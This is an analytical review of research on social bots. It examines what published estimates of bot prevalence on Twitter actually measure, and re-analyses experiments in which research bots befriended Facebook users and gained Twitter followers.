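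Bessi and Ferrara therefore scored fewer than 2% of the bots they estimated. The other 393,000 or so come from assuming that bots were as common among the remaining 2.7 million accounts as among the 50,000 most active ones, which they sampled. But those 50,000 had posted about 250 tweets each on average, compared with about three each for the rest. Bessi and Ferrara argued that their sample gave them enough statistical power to extrapolate, but even a very large sample of the most active accounts is weak evidence of how common bots are among accounts that tweeted three times about a debate.

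The estimated share of tweets from bots depends much less on the extrapolation. The 7,183 flagged accounts alone posted 11% of all 20.7 million tweets, so bots would have posted that share even if none of the unscored accounts were bots. In that case, bots would have been only 0.3% of the accounts. Setting aside classifier error, the study supports a range of roughly 11% to 19% for tweets, but its figure for accounts could be wrong by a factor of fifty.

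Bots' share also changed from day to day. In the first week, people posted 5,000 to 10,000 tweets an hour and bots posted 1,000 to 2,000. After the debates, people's tweets peaked at 60,000 to 80,000 an hour and bots' at about 10,000. People tweeted more when something happened, while bots tweeted at a steadier rate, so bots' share would have been smaller in a sample from debate nights alone than in one from the quiet days between them.

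### Why some estimates are above half

Wojcik, Messing and colleagues (2018) estimated in the Pew Research Center report *Bots in the Twittersphere* that suspected bots posted 66% of tweeted links to popular websites. They analyzed about 1.2 million tweets posted between 27 July and 11 September 2017 by 140,545 accounts with English as their profile language. The tweets came from the random 1% of public tweets that Twitter made available, and the researchers kept only those that linked to one of 2,315 widely shared sites. They counted a retweet of somebody else's link as a link posted by the retweeter.

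The 66% figure covers only tweets that link to popular sites, so it leaves out ordinary conversation. If 200 of every 1,000 tweets linked to a popular site, and bots posted 66% of those but only 10% of the other 800, bots would post 132 + 80 = 212 of the 1,000 tweets, or 21%. The 200 and the 10% are invented, but they show that bots could post 66% of the tweets with these links and a much lower share of all tweets. Bots are especially good at posting links, because software can easily take headlines from a website and tweet them.

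The share also varied with the type of site. Suspected bots posted 90% of the links to adult sites, 76% of those to sports sites and 62% of those to celebrity sites. They posted 66% of the links to news and current events sites, but 89% of those to sites that mostly compile other outlets' stories and 57% of those to news sites with political content. They also posted about 50% of the links that led back to Twitter, and leaving those links out raises their overall share from 66% to 70%. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of all links to news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active humans.

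Many of these accounts were not social bots in the sense of posing as people. Wojcik and colleagues counted any account that Botometer scored at 0.43 or higher as a bot, and their examples of Twitter bots include an account that announces new titles on Netflix and another that posts pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Excluding the 1,980 suspected bots that had verified accounts left the result at 66%.

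Suspected bots also made up about 43% of the accounts in the sample, a share implied by the report's suspension figures. By the time the researchers checked, Twitter had suspended 5,592 of the suspected bots and 1,634 of the other accounts, and the report gives the bots' suspension rate as 4.6 times that of the humans. The 43% share is far above most estimates for Twitter as a whole, which is expected in a sample of accounts that share links. The report does not cover how many people saw or clicked on the links.

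Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017) report in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* that bots were "involved in 54.59% of all information flows", where a flow is a transfer of information from one user to another. The figure comes from a simulation, and they don't explain how it worked.

"Involved" means that a bot was at one or both ends. In the Catalan data, bots were involved in 19% + 3% + 2% = 24% of interactions, although they received only 5%. For Gilani's sample, four students labelled 3,535 accounts from April 2016 by hand and classified 1,525, or 43%, as bots. If information flowed between these accounts at random, both ends would be human in 0.57 × 0.57, or 32%, of cases, and a bot would be involved in the other 68%. The 54.59% result is lower, so by itself it is not evidence that bots played an outsized part in spreading information. One possible reason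 is that bots and people mostly retweeted their own kind. Gilani and colleagues found that bots retweeted other bots more than three times as often as they retweeted humans, and humans retweeted other humans more than twice as often as they retweeted bots.

The 43% is not an estimate for Twitter either. Gilani and colleagues picked accounts from four bands of popularity, from about 1,000 followers to more than 9 million, and counted any account that consistently used automation as a bot, including those of CNN and National Geographic. Bots posted 52% of the sample's tweets and retweets, but 50 accounts in the top band, 25 of them bots, posted more than half of the sample's total. Among the accounts with about 1,000 followers, which are the closest to ordinary users, bots were 39% of the accounts and made 76% of the posts.

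The table puts these measurements next to what each is a share of.

| Study | Year of data | The percentage is a share of | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella and colleagues | 2017 | Interactions, by who received them | 5% |
| Stella and colleagues | 2017 | Interactions, by who made them | 21% |
| Bessi and Ferrara | 2016 | Tweets about the US election | 19%, or 11% without extrapolation |
| Pastor-Galindo and colleagues | 2019 | Interactions with a bot at either end | 5% |
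| Pastor-Galindo and colleagues | 2019 | The same, without human-to-human retweets | 66.4% |
| Gilani and colleagues | 2016 | Simulated flows with a bot at either end | 54.59% |
| Wojcik and colleagues | 2017 | Links to 2,315 popular websites | 66% |

Every figure over 50% comes from a count that leaves out most of what people do on Twitter or from a sample with unusually many bots. When studies count all the activity in a political conversation, bots' share is mostly between about 3% and 24%. The climate protests are an exception at the lower cut-offs, with bots posting 45% or more of the tweets, but their share falls to 11% at a cut-off of 0.80.

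Later papers often drop these distinctions when they quote the numbers. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of the literature, lists the Pew result as "66% of popular content", although Pew's figure covers only links. From studies that put spam content at roughly 18% to 30%, the survey infers that at least about 20% of everything on Twitter is spam. But several of those studies covered elections and other political conversations, which researchers chose partly because they expected to find bots there. *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) describes the 400,000 bots in the US election conversation as one fifth of the total, but they were about one seventh of the accounts and posted roughly one fifth of the tweets.

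### How many accounts are bots

The most widely quoted figure for Twitter as a whole still comes from Varol's team, which estimated that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts were bots. The team's classifier had an error rate about as large as that share. The estimate excludes inactive accounts and those in other languages, and *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* notes that researchers have rarely studied political bots outside Western countries.

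Twitter's own estimate was lower. Gilani and colleagues cite a 2014 securities filing in which the company put fake or spam accounts at 13.5 million, or 5% of its users. That estimate and the 9% to 15% may both be right, because fake accounts include sockpuppets and leave out openly automated feeds. Twitter also calculated its percentage from all its users, while Varol's team looked only at active accounts in one language. The company could see login records and other private signals that outside researchers lacked, but those researchers had no way to check its count.

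Estimates for single conversations vary even more. In their review of earlier work, Pastor-Galindo and colleagues report that bots made up 0.56% of accounts in a study of riots in 2017 and 2018, 0.29% in a study of three global events in 2016, and 18% in a study of a set of elections. Part of the difference is due to the methods. The global events study used a detector called DeBot, the riot study used Botometer with a cut-off of 0.6, and the election study mostly used a cut-off of 0.5.

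Bots' share of accounts is also a poor guide to their share of posts. The 0.29% of accounts that DeBot flagged had posted 12% of the tweets, and in Shao and colleagues' study of low-credibility articles, bots were 6% of the accounts but posted 31% of the tweets. In the Spanish and Catalan conversations, however, the accounts classified as bots posted less on average than the humans. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues give 9% to 15% as the bots' share of both accounts and tweets in Varol's study, which would be right only if bots tweeted as much as humans on average.

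The most recent broad figure is from Ng and Carley, who put the split at 20% bots and 80% humans in social media chatter about global events. They also count openly automated accounts, so the share of social bots in the narrower sense should be lower. The paper appeared in 2025, but its data include posts from the coronavirus pandemic, so the 20% doesn't describe X in 2025. Outsiders would now struggle to produce an up-to-date count on the same scale because they lack free data and a live Botometer.

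### What is known about Facebook

There is no known public count of bots' reshares on Facebook comparable to the Twitter figures, because outside researchers could not see which accounts had shared a post. Boshmaf's team showed in an experiment what bots can do on Facebook, but did not measure how many other bots exist there.

A company estimate of fake accounts would not show what share of Facebook's posts and reshares comes from bots. It would include false profiles that people run by hand, and it would not measure how much the accounts post or how often anyone shares their posts. If bots were 5% of Facebook's accounts, they could be making 1% of the shares or 30%, since the ratio between accounts and activity varied at least that much on Twitter.

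There is no good reason to apply Twitter's percentages to Facebook. The Twitter studies counted a bot's retweets whether or not it had followers, while a bot on Facebook has no friends to share with until people accept its requests. This may well make bots' share of reshares lower on Facebook, but no one has published data that would test this. Meta could test it with its own resharing records, though someone would still have to determine which accounts were bots.

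## How bots gain friends on Facebook

In 2011, Boshmaf and colleagues at the University of British Columbia published the best-known experiment on how bots gain friends on Facebook. They ran 102 social bots for eight weeks. The bots sent 8,570 friend requests, and people accepted 3,055, about 36%. The researchers chose Facebook because they expected it to be difficult. People there mostly connected with friends and family they knew offline, and an automated defence, the Facebook Immune System, checked every action on the site. The university's ethics board approved the study, and the team deleted the data after analysing it.

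### The experiment

The bots had 49 male and 53 female profiles and posted random quotations as status updates. They first befriended each other, because earlier research had found that a profile looks most appealing when its number of friends is close to the average, then about 130 on Facebook. Next they sent friend requests to 5,053 random users, and later they unfriended each other. In the last six weeks, they sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted them.

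| Who received the request | Requests | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random users, from male profiles | 2,391 | 381 | 15.9% |
| Random users, from female profiles | 2,662 | 595 | 22.3% |
| All random users | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of people who had accepted | 3,517 | 1,921 | 54.6% |
| Total as published | 8,570 | 3,055 | 35.6% |

The published acceptances, 976 in the first round and 1,921 in the second, add up to 2,897, which is 158 short of the published total of 3,055. A simple misprint is unlikely, because the published rate of 54.6% matches the 1,921. A news story from the month before the conference, The Register's *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data*, gives 2,079 acceptances (59%) for the second round, which would make the total exactly 3,055. The 2,079 may come from an earlier draft. Boshmaf and colleagues repeat the 3,055 in the slides for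 their talk without explaining the difference. The difference has little effect on the overall acceptance rate, which is 34% with the lower total and 36% with the higher one.

In the first round, 86% of the people who accepted a bot's friend request did so within three days. Users with more friends were more likely to accept. The bots also received 331 friend requests from friends of their new friends.

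Facebook blocked 20 of the bots, all with female profiles. These were 38% of the female profiles, which had gained friends more easily than the male ones in the first round. The researchers found that users had reported these 20 as spam, and saw no sign that Facebook had noticed the campaign as a whole. Facebook disputed this, telling The Register that the bots had done unrealistically well because they used a trusted university internet address. It also said that its defences had a higher success rate according to its own records, but gave no number. The objection about the address is reasonable for blocking but matters less for the acceptance rates, because users could not see what address a friend request came from.

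The 19.3% also only approximates the rate for Facebook users in general. The random sample left out people who hid their list of friends, and they may well be warier of strangers. But people who had stopped logging in counted as not accepting.

Other experiments with fake profiles of strangers found similar acceptance rates. Boshmaf and colleagues cite one by Bilge and colleagues in which about 20% of people accepted a request from a stranger's fake profile, while over 60% accepted one from a copy of an existing friend's profile. In an experiment described in *Why most people fall for fake profiles and online propaganda*, the researcher Arun Vishwanath sent friend requests from fake Facebook accounts to 141 college students. Of these, 18% accepted right away, 30% refused, and 52% were still considering the request two weeks later. Those who accepted told him they had believed the profile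 belonged to a real person.

### Mutual friends and the 80% figure

Two people are more likely to become friends if they have a friend in common. Sociologists call this triadic closure, because the new tie closes a triangle. Suppose Dan accepts a bot's request, and the bot then sends one to his friend Eva. Eva sees Dan listed as a mutual friend and may wrongly conclude that he knows the sender. The acceptance rate in the second round was 2.8 times that in the first, close to the threefold increase that an earlier study had found for requests between people with mutual friends.

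The most quoted result of the experiment, a success rate of "up to 80%", comes from the second round. Acceptance rose with the number of mutual friends, reaching 80% among people who shared 11 or more friends with the bot. The rate for the whole experiment was 36%, but the abstracts of the paper and its journal version, *Design and analysis of a social botnet* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2013), omit this figure and give the 80%. The Register wrongly reported that the bots could reach about 80% "with further refinements", when some users had already accepted at that rate.

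Mutual friends probably don't explain the whole increase. Somebody with 1,000 friends appears on 1,000 friends lists, so people found through such lists tend to have more friends than people chosen at random. The first round had shown that users with many friends accept requests more readily, and they are also more likely to share several friends with a bot. The bots had also changed, since by then they had real people among their friends. To isolate the effect of mutual friends, the researchers would have had to send requests to similar users, some with mutual friends and some without. Still, even the most popular users in the random sample accepted fewer than half of the requests, so popularity alone is unlikely to account for a rate of 80%.

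### Requests to chosen employees

*Homing Socialbots* (Elyashar, Fire and colleagues, 2013) tested whether bots could befriend specific people at a chosen organisation, which Boshmaf's bots had not tried to do. The researchers, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, randomly picked ten employees at each of two technology companies. The bots sent friend requests to the employees' colleagues first, then to the employees themselves. Five of the ten accepted at one company and seven at the other.

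*Guided Socialbots*, a longer account by Elyashar, Fire and colleagues, adds a third company, where four of the ten chosen people accepted. Facebook disabled the bot meant for a fourth company. Altogether, 16 of the 30 chosen people accepted (53%), close to the rate in Boshmaf's second round. Of all 457 current and former employees who received a request, including those 30, 172 accepted (38%).

The bots approached colleagues first because of triadic closure, the tendency of people to befriend their friends' friends, but the results are weak evidence that this worked. All 30 chosen people had at least four mutual friends with the bot when it approached them. Those who accepted had 9.5 on average and those who didn't had 8.7, a negligible difference. At the third company, one person with 19 mutual friends turned the bot down while another with six accepted. Thirty people are too few to overturn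 a pattern found among thousands, and additional mutual friends may matter less once there are several. But the researchers sent no requests to comparable employees without first befriending their colleagues, so nobody knows how many of the 16 people who accepted would have done so anyway.

The bots had also made friends outside the companies, starting with strangers who had more than 1,000 friends each. The third company's bot sent requests to 58 of these strangers, and 33 accepted (57%), nearly three times the rate among Boshmaf's random users. Over 20 days, another 96 people sent requests to this bot, so most of its 129 friends outside the company had approached it themselves.

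*Organizational Intrusion*, an earlier paper by the same group (Elishar, Fire and colleagues), reports that 57 of 126 current and former employees of a software company (45%) accepted a bot's friend request. At a second company, a bot's new friends let it identify 469 current and former employees, compared with 413 from public profiles alone. These papers are not independent replications, because the 50% and 70% in *Homing Socialbots* reappear in *Guided Socialbots*, and the numbers of employees and ties found at those two companies are identical to those in *Organizational Intrusion*. The evidence on specific targets therefore covers only 30 people at three companies.

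### What acceptance proves

An accepted friend request shows that the person found the profile convincing enough to accept, but not that they will read the bot's posts, believe them or share them. Boshmaf and colleagues collected their bots' news feeds and the messages on people's profiles, but analysed only personal data that could be worth money. They did not measure how many friends saw a bot's posts or shared them. Their slides include a page headed "Messages Received", so some people evidently wrote to the bots, but there is no count.

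Accepting a fake profile as a friend can do harm even if the profile never posts anything, because the profile can then see personal data. Before the experiment, outsiders could see the email addresses of 2.4% of the people who became the bots' friends. Afterwards, the bots could see the addresses of 71.8%. For birth dates, the share rose from 3.5% to 72.4%. Some of Vishwanath's students also gave their new "friend" their home address or student ID number.

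Boshmaf and colleagues also counted 1,085,785 friends of the bots' friends, whose profiles the bots could reach by looking through their friends' lists. Many of these people lost some privacy without accepting a bot's friend request, as the share whose birth dates were visible rose from 4.5% to 53.8%. The count doesn't measure the audience for the bots' posts, which would reach these people through friendships only if the bots' friends passed them on.

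The bots' direct audience was much smaller, at 3,055 friends among 102 bots. Each bot had about 30 friends on average, less than a quarter of what an ordinary user had. If every bot had posted the same message and every friend had seen it, it would have reached about 3,000 people. Most of the bots had similar success, and the top 14% made only 30% of the friends.

### Why Facebook's engineers expected fake accounts to spread little

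In *Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 description of Facebook's defences, the engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla wrote that fake accounts "have limited virality" because they are not central in the network and lack trusted connections. Fake accounts also have no history of their own. The engineers thought attackers gained more from accounts stolen from real people, because the friends of a stolen account already trusted it.

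The engineers did see harm in fake accounts. They described attackers using them in large numbers to like or befriend something and so raise its reputation or ranking. This fake engagement requires no human friends. But the engineers' most striking example of rapid spread involved real users, who copied chain letters into their status updates. These letters had at times reached 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes.

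Boshmaf and colleagues took their results as evidence against this view, and suspected that it led Facebook to underestimate fake accounts. Their bots did make friends with real people, including many who shared friends with each other, but this doesn't show that those friends trusted the bots. A person who accepts a stranger after a glance at the mutual friends may still ignore whatever the stranger posts, and with about 30 friends each, the bots were hardly central in the network. The engineers gave no figures on how far posts from fake accounts travelled. The experiment therefore undermines one premise of the engineers' argument, that fake accounts lack connections, but doesn't test their conclusion that posts from these accounts have limited spread.

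Later research with Facebook's own data supports Boshmaf's view that fake accounts can make many real friends. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), two of whom worked at Facebook, found in *Friend or Faux* that many fake accounts rarely or never had a friend request rejected, which was also true of many real accounts. They also cite research suggesting that fake accounts with many real friends are fairly common on social networks. Their data cover fake accounts of every kind, including some that people ran by hand. The fake accounts that got past Facebook's initial checks equaled roughly 5% of its monthly users in 2019.

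Users differed widely in how well they told real accounts from fake ones. Just over a third were at least 1.5 times as likely to accept one kind as the other, usually the real one, while the rest accepted both at roughly similar rates. An average acceptance rate doesn't show this difference. A bot with 30 friends may have found 30 people who accept nearly everyone, and their friendship is weak evidence that they trust the bot.

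### What has changed since

Breuer and colleagues used these differences to detect new fake accounts. Suppose a careful user accepts 80% of requests from real accounts but only 10% of those from fake ones. If she accepts a request from a new account, the odds that it is fake fall to an eighth. If she rejects it, the odds rise 4.5-fold (90% divided by 20%). The method combines this evidence from everyone the account has approached, and also accounts for whether fake accounts tend to choose the same people. In tests on Facebook's network, it achieved an AUC above 0.9 for accounts that had sent only a few requests. Boshmaf's team had criticised Facebook for relying on users to report bots, but this method can use ordinary refusals, even if nobody recognises the account as fake.

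Facebook friendships have also become a less important route into people's feeds. In 2021, 57% of the posts people saw came from friends and family, according to Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). In the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts made up 20.2% of what Americans saw in their feeds, while 36.6% were recommended posts from accounts, pages and groups they weren't connected to, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The categories may not match exactly, but the drop is too large for that to explain most of it. A bot that makes 30 friends today probably gets less of their attention than it would have in 2011, unless Facebook's system recommends its posts widely.

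People have moved much of their own sharing to private messages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's antitrust ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Fraudsters can use friendships to reach people there. The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook* describes fake profiles that collect mutual friends over time to look legitimate and then send scam messages. This is triadic closure again, used for fraud instead of spreading posts.

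Meta (2026) announced in March that it was testing warnings on suspicious friend requests. Signs that can trigger a warning include few mutual friends and a profile that lists a different country. The warnings appear on both sent and received requests, so if they had existed at the time, they could also have reached the 331 people who sent requests to Boshmaf's bots. How much the warnings reduce acceptance is unknown, and the acceptance rates from Boshmaf's and Elyashar's experiments predate them.

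## How bots gain followers and replies on Twitter

A bot on Twitter can follow anyone, but it has to get people's attention before they will follow it back. A follow, like, retweet, mention or reply notifies the other person, who may then look at the bot's profile. The bots in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading* (2020), for example, followed people and liked their tweets to make them more likely to follow back. Some bots have aimed replies and mentions at influential users, according to *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), but bots generally reply and mention less than people do.

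Some accounts follow back nearly everyone, and some of those accounts are bots themselves, so a follow-back doesn't always come from a person the bot has convinced. The bots in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), an experiment on how hashtags spread, drew their first followers from new users with few followers and from other bots, since both tend to follow back.

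### An experiment with 120 bots

In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues ran 120 bots for 30 days and counted how many users followed them or responded to their tweets. Each bot had a name, a biography and a photograph, and was inactive at night. The researchers varied four things.

Half the bots had male profiles and half had female ones. Half became active at random intervals of up to an hour, and the other half at intervals of up to two hours. Each time, a bot posted or retweeted something and followed one to five people. Half the bots posted only copies of other people's tweets. The rest also posted sentences, such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see", from a Markov generator, a program that strings words together according to how often they follow one another in a sample of text. The sample was recent tweets by the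 people the bot was trying to attract.

The bots also differed in whom they followed. One group of 40 targeted 200 random users, another targeted 200 users who had tweeted about web programming, and the last targeted 200 software developers who were closely connected to each other. The researchers judged all 600 targets to be human after looking at their profiles and tweets.

Over the month, the 120 bots received 4,999 follows from 1,952 users, or about 42 per bot. They also received 2,128 interactions from 1,187 users, or about 18 per bot. More than a fifth of the bots gained over 100 followers, when 46% of Twitter users had fewer than 100. Twitter suspended 38 of the bots.

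Most of the interactions took very little effort. In a longer account of the same experiment, *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network* (2016), Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues report that 33% were likes, 29% retweets, 13% mentions and 7% replies. The bots received an average of a little over one reply each in a month.

### Whether the followers were people

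Before the experiment began, the 40 bots in each group followed each other so that no profile looked empty. This would have made 40 × 39 = 1,560 follows in each group, or 4,680 in all. The published total of 4,999 can't include all of these, because that would leave only 319 follows for more than 1,800 other followers.

The 2014 paper doesn't say whether it counted the bots' follows of each other, but the 2016 version says it excludes them. The 2016 version also gives lower totals of 4,601 follows and 1,991 interactions (about 38 and 17 per bot), without explaining why. The number of distinct followers is still 1,952. Removing the bots would have lowered that number, so the 2014 count probably excluded them too. The 2016 version states the exclusion only for follows, and the bots also retweeted accounts they followed, including each other. But counting all those retweets would probably have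 put the interaction total far above 1,991.

A bigger problem is that at least 1,352 of the bots' 1,952 followers, more than two thirds, were not among the 600 targets, and the researchers had not checked whether these accounts were human. They had found the bots on their own, since the bots followed nobody outside their target lists except some accounts that had followed them first. Some were probably automated. Ready-made Twitter tools could follow everyone who used a certain hashtag, and Freitas and colleagues saw the average follower count dip in the first few days, which they attributed to other bots that unfollowed when they got no follow in return.

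The paper doesn't give a follow-back rate, but its figures imply a rough ceiling. On the published schedule, each bot would have followed its 200 targets in about a week, so the 120 bots would have made 24,000 follows. At least 1,352 of the 4,601 follows they received came from accounts that weren't targets, so targets made at most 3,249, a follow-back rate of 14%. If the 38 bots that Twitter suspended had followed nobody before they were caught, the ceiling would be 20%. Either way, the bots probably did no better with their chosen targets than Boshmaf's bots did with random Facebook users, 19% of whom accepted their friend requests.

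### Activity, gender and choice of targets

For each group of targets, there were eight combinations of gender, activity and posting method, with five bots in each. Freitas and colleagues averaged the results for each combination and fitted this equation:

average followers = Q₀ + Q(gender) × ±1 + Q(activity) × ±1 + Q(posting) × ±1 + four terms for combinations of the factors

The sign depends on the bots' setting, for example +1 for high activity and −1 for low. A factor with a bigger Q affects the result more, and its share of the variation is its Q squared divided by the sum of all seven squared Qs.

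| Targets | Activity | Posting method | Gender | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 54% | 12% | 7% | 26% |
| Web programmers | 73% | 3% | 4% | 21% |
| Connected developers | 49% | 2% | 21% | 28% |

Activity mattered most in every group. In the 2016 version, activity's share rises to 62% among random users and is almost unchanged in the other two groups. Activity also explained about 40% of the variation in interactions in each group. Gender made no significant difference across all the bots, although the connected developers were more likely to follow female profiles.

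The gender difference among the connected developers may be due to chance. The equation has eight unknowns and only eight averages to fit, so it always fits perfectly and leaves no way to estimate random error. Even if none of the factors had any effect, each of the seven terms would account for about 14% of the variation on average. Gender's 21% in this group is not far above that, while activity's 49% to 73% is well above it.

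Bots that posted Markov sentences received far more interactions than bots that only copied tweets, and Freitas and colleagues concluded that Twitter users can't tell simple machine-written text from human tweets. The suspensions make this surprising finding doubtful. Most of the suspended bots were among the last 30 the researchers created, all of which combined low activity with Markov sentences. The analysis covers only the surviving bots, so most of its Markov bots were highly active, while the copying bots were a more even mixture. Activity could therefore account for much of the difference in interactions. In the conference version of the paper, Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues (2015) found that the posting method made very little difference to how many followers a bot gained.

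Most of the bots Twitter caught were from the less active half, which doesn't support the researchers' warning that more active bots are more likely to be caught. The researchers suspected that Twitter had noticed many accounts coming from the same internet addresses.

The bots that followed web programmers gained the most followers, and those following the connected developers gained the fewest. Freitas and colleagues took this to mean that tightly connected groups are much harder to enter. That may be right, but the connected developers also had more followers than the other targets, and people with many followers may be choosier about whom they follow back. The researchers noted that their result differs from that of Elyashar's team, whose Facebook bots got into organisations by befriending colleagues first.

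### Shared interests and friends of friends

In *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?*, Hosseini Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour (2019) tested whether bots are more influential when they resemble the people they approach. Homophily is people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves. The researchers ran 256 bots, 128 at a time, for 40 days each.

In the first round, some bots retweeted popular posts about art, sport or politics, and others retweeted popular posts on any subject. Bots with a subject generally did better, and those that retweeted posts about art did best. Bots that also liked posts on their subject did better than bots that didn't like any posts. Gender again made no noticeable difference.

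In the second round, every bot had an interest in art. Some followed random users, while others followed people connected to the bot's existing followers or to accounts it already followed. Some also retweeted or liked a post by each person they followed, or retweeted a popular post with a hashtag that the person had used.

| Bots' approach | Number of bots, from the design | Average followers |
|---|---|---|
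| Random users, no shared interests | 4 | 80 |
| Random users, shared interests | 28 | 80 |
| Friends of friends, no shared interests | 12 | 136 |
| Friends of friends, shared interests | 84 | 209 |

Showing an interest in random users' posts brought bots no extra followers. Following friends of friends did, and combining the two tactics brought the most. This looks like triadic closure, which had also helped Boshmaf's bots on Facebook, but the baseline of 80 comes from only four bots. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues also point out that retweeting after a follow makes a bot more active, so its extra followers may have come from the activity rather than from any resemblance.

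The second round brought 27,537 follows from 24,845 accounts, or about 215 per bot, more than five times as many as in Freitas's experiment. The bots' ability to pass as people probably doesn't explain the whole difference. They started by following accounts that each followed more than 5,000 others. The friends of friends they approached next may well have included many accounts that follow back automatically, and the researchers don't report checking how many of the followers were people.

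This may also explain why approaching friends of friends worked here, while Freitas's bots struggled with the connected developers. Developers who know each other's work are a very different audience from the followers of accounts that follow thousands of strangers.

For *Why a Socialbot is Effective in Twitter?* (2017), Fazil and Abulaish ran 98 bots with profiles from six countries for 30 days. According to a summary by Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues, the Indian profiles attracted the most users, gender had no significant effect, and following people worked better than the other activities tested. Twitter suspended none of these bots, nor any of the 256 in the later experiment.

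### Klout scores

Several of these studies also measured success with Klout, a now-discontinued commercial score that rated a person's online influence from 1 to 100. The company kept the formula secret, but the score rose with followers, retweets and mentions, and with the influence of the people who retweeted.

Messias, Schmidt and colleagues (2013), in *You followed my bot! Transforming robots into influential users in Twitter*, built two simple bots, one posing as a Brazilian journalist, to test Klout and a rival called Twitalyzer. The bots reached Klout scores of 37.5 and 12.3. In Freitas's experiment, the top bot scored 42 after a month of reposting strangers' tweets. Fabrício Benevenuto, a computer scientist who worked on both studies, scored 27.

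Messias and colleagues concluded that systems such as Klout lack a good way of measuring influence. That fits the evidence much better than the idea that the bot had more influence than the scientist who helped to build it. Klout scores were also partly based on followers and retweets, so a study that finds that the bots with the most followers had the highest Klout scores has partly counted the same followers twice. The score doesn't measure whether anybody read a bot's posts or changed their mind because of them.

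### Which users respond to bots

The Social Bot Challenge, a contest in early 2011, scored only responses from a fixed list of 500 Twitter users, all interested in cats. Its results therefore show how bots did with their targets, which Freitas's experiment can't separate from the follows they picked up elsewhere. Three teams each ran a lead bot for two weeks, and two also had supporting bots. A team got one point when a target followed its lead bot and three when a target replied to, mentioned or retweeted it. Wagner, Mitter and colleagues (2012) analysed the results in *When social bots attack*.

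| Lead bot | How it behaved | Targets who followed it | Replies, mentions and retweets by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| @sarahbalham | 143 tweets, few replies or hashtags | 119 (24%) | 17 |
| @ninjzz | Cautious in the first week, much more aggressive in the second | 99 (20%) | 28 |
| @JamesMTitus | Many tweets, replies, retweets and hashtags | 107 (21%) | 198 |

The three bots gained nearly the same number of followers, but the one that talked to people most got about twelve times as many responses as the quietest. This at most suggests that a bot has to address people to get responses but can gain followers without saying much. There were only three bots, each with its own invented personality, and the 198 responses may have come from a few talkative people.

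That seems to conflict with Freitas's finding that activity brings followers. One possible explanation is that the contest counted only accounts on its target list, while posting more often also attracts others, including automated accounts that look for keywords. Another is that Freitas's active bots both posted and followed people more often, so either could have produced the result.

Of the 500 targets, 202 (40%) followed or responded to a bot at least once. For 87 of them, the first time was on the second day, and Wagner and colleagues suspected that some of these 87 used software that follows back automatically. To study what distinguished the people who responded, the researchers excluded everyone who had first done so before the seventh day, which left 76 who responded later and 298 who never did.

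Their best classifiers told the two groups apart 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful clue was how many different accounts a person already interacted with. Those who responded to bots also used more of their tweets for conversation, divided their attention among more people, and used more emotional and social words. Wagner and colleagues found it intriguing that these users had not learned to spot bots from talking to strangers online.

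A simpler explanation is that people who answer many accounts will answer some bots too. The researchers called anyone who responded "susceptible", which would have included a person who replied to ask whether the account was a bot. They had less success predicting how often somebody would respond, which is unsurprising with 97 features and only 76 people.

*Which Users Reply to and Interact with Twitter Social Bots?* (Wald, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues, 2013) studied 610 users and found that Klout scores and numbers of friends and followers were good predictors of who would interact with a bot. This fits the same explanation, since Klout scores partly measured how much a person interacted with others.

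Response rates were much lower in another 2011 experiment, analysed by Mitter, Wagner and Strohmaier (2013) in *Understanding The Impact Of Socialbot Attacks In Online Social Networks*. Nine bots had 300 targets each. Of the 2,700 targets, 192 (7%) followed a bot and 232 (9%) communicated with one. It is unclear why these rates are so far below those of the cat contest, though most of the contest's targets tweeted more than once a day, and they shared an interest that a bot could easily fake.

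The nine bots also aimed to get their targets to connect with each other. They posted recommendations such as "you would like my #friend", followed by another target's name. According to an earlier report on the experiment, this was a great success, as targets formed about 43% more new ties while the bots were active than in the 33 days before.

Mitter and colleagues checked what had come before each new tie. Excluding ties between people who had already interacted directly, there were 3.36 new ties a day before the bots arrived and 4.91 afterwards. Of the later ties, a bot alone could have prompted 0.33 a day, and either a bot or another person could have prompted a further 0.29. Attributing all of these to the bots would explain 0.62 of the increase of 1.55 ties a day. For half of the new ties, the data contained no possible cause. Over a longer period, the bots' possible share rose from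 13% to 23%, but the study had no comparison group without bots during the same weeks, so other events could explain much of the change.

### Replies and language models

The larger experiments are a poor guide to bots that converse. Freitas's text generator could not produce mentions, and after an opening tweet, Hosseini Moghaddam's bots only followed, liked and retweeted. Savvopoulos, Vikatos and Benevenuto studied automated chatting in *Socialbots' First Words* (2018), but before today's language models existed. Of the bots described above, @JamesMTitus, from 2011, most resembles a modern reply bot.

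A language model can write a relevant answer to almost any post, which the Markov generator could not. If the pattern from the cat contest holds, this should bring bots more replies but not necessarily more followers. People might also become warier, since a fluent, friendly reply from a stranger is no longer much evidence that a person wrote it. Both are predictions, and the experiments from 2011 to 2019 can't show which effect is stronger on X now.

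On Weibo, comments by the openly automated CommentRobot increased engagement with the posts it commented on, according to INFORMS. This is limited evidence of how bots gain followers and replies, because more engagement with a post doesn't necessarily mean that people follow or reply to the bot.

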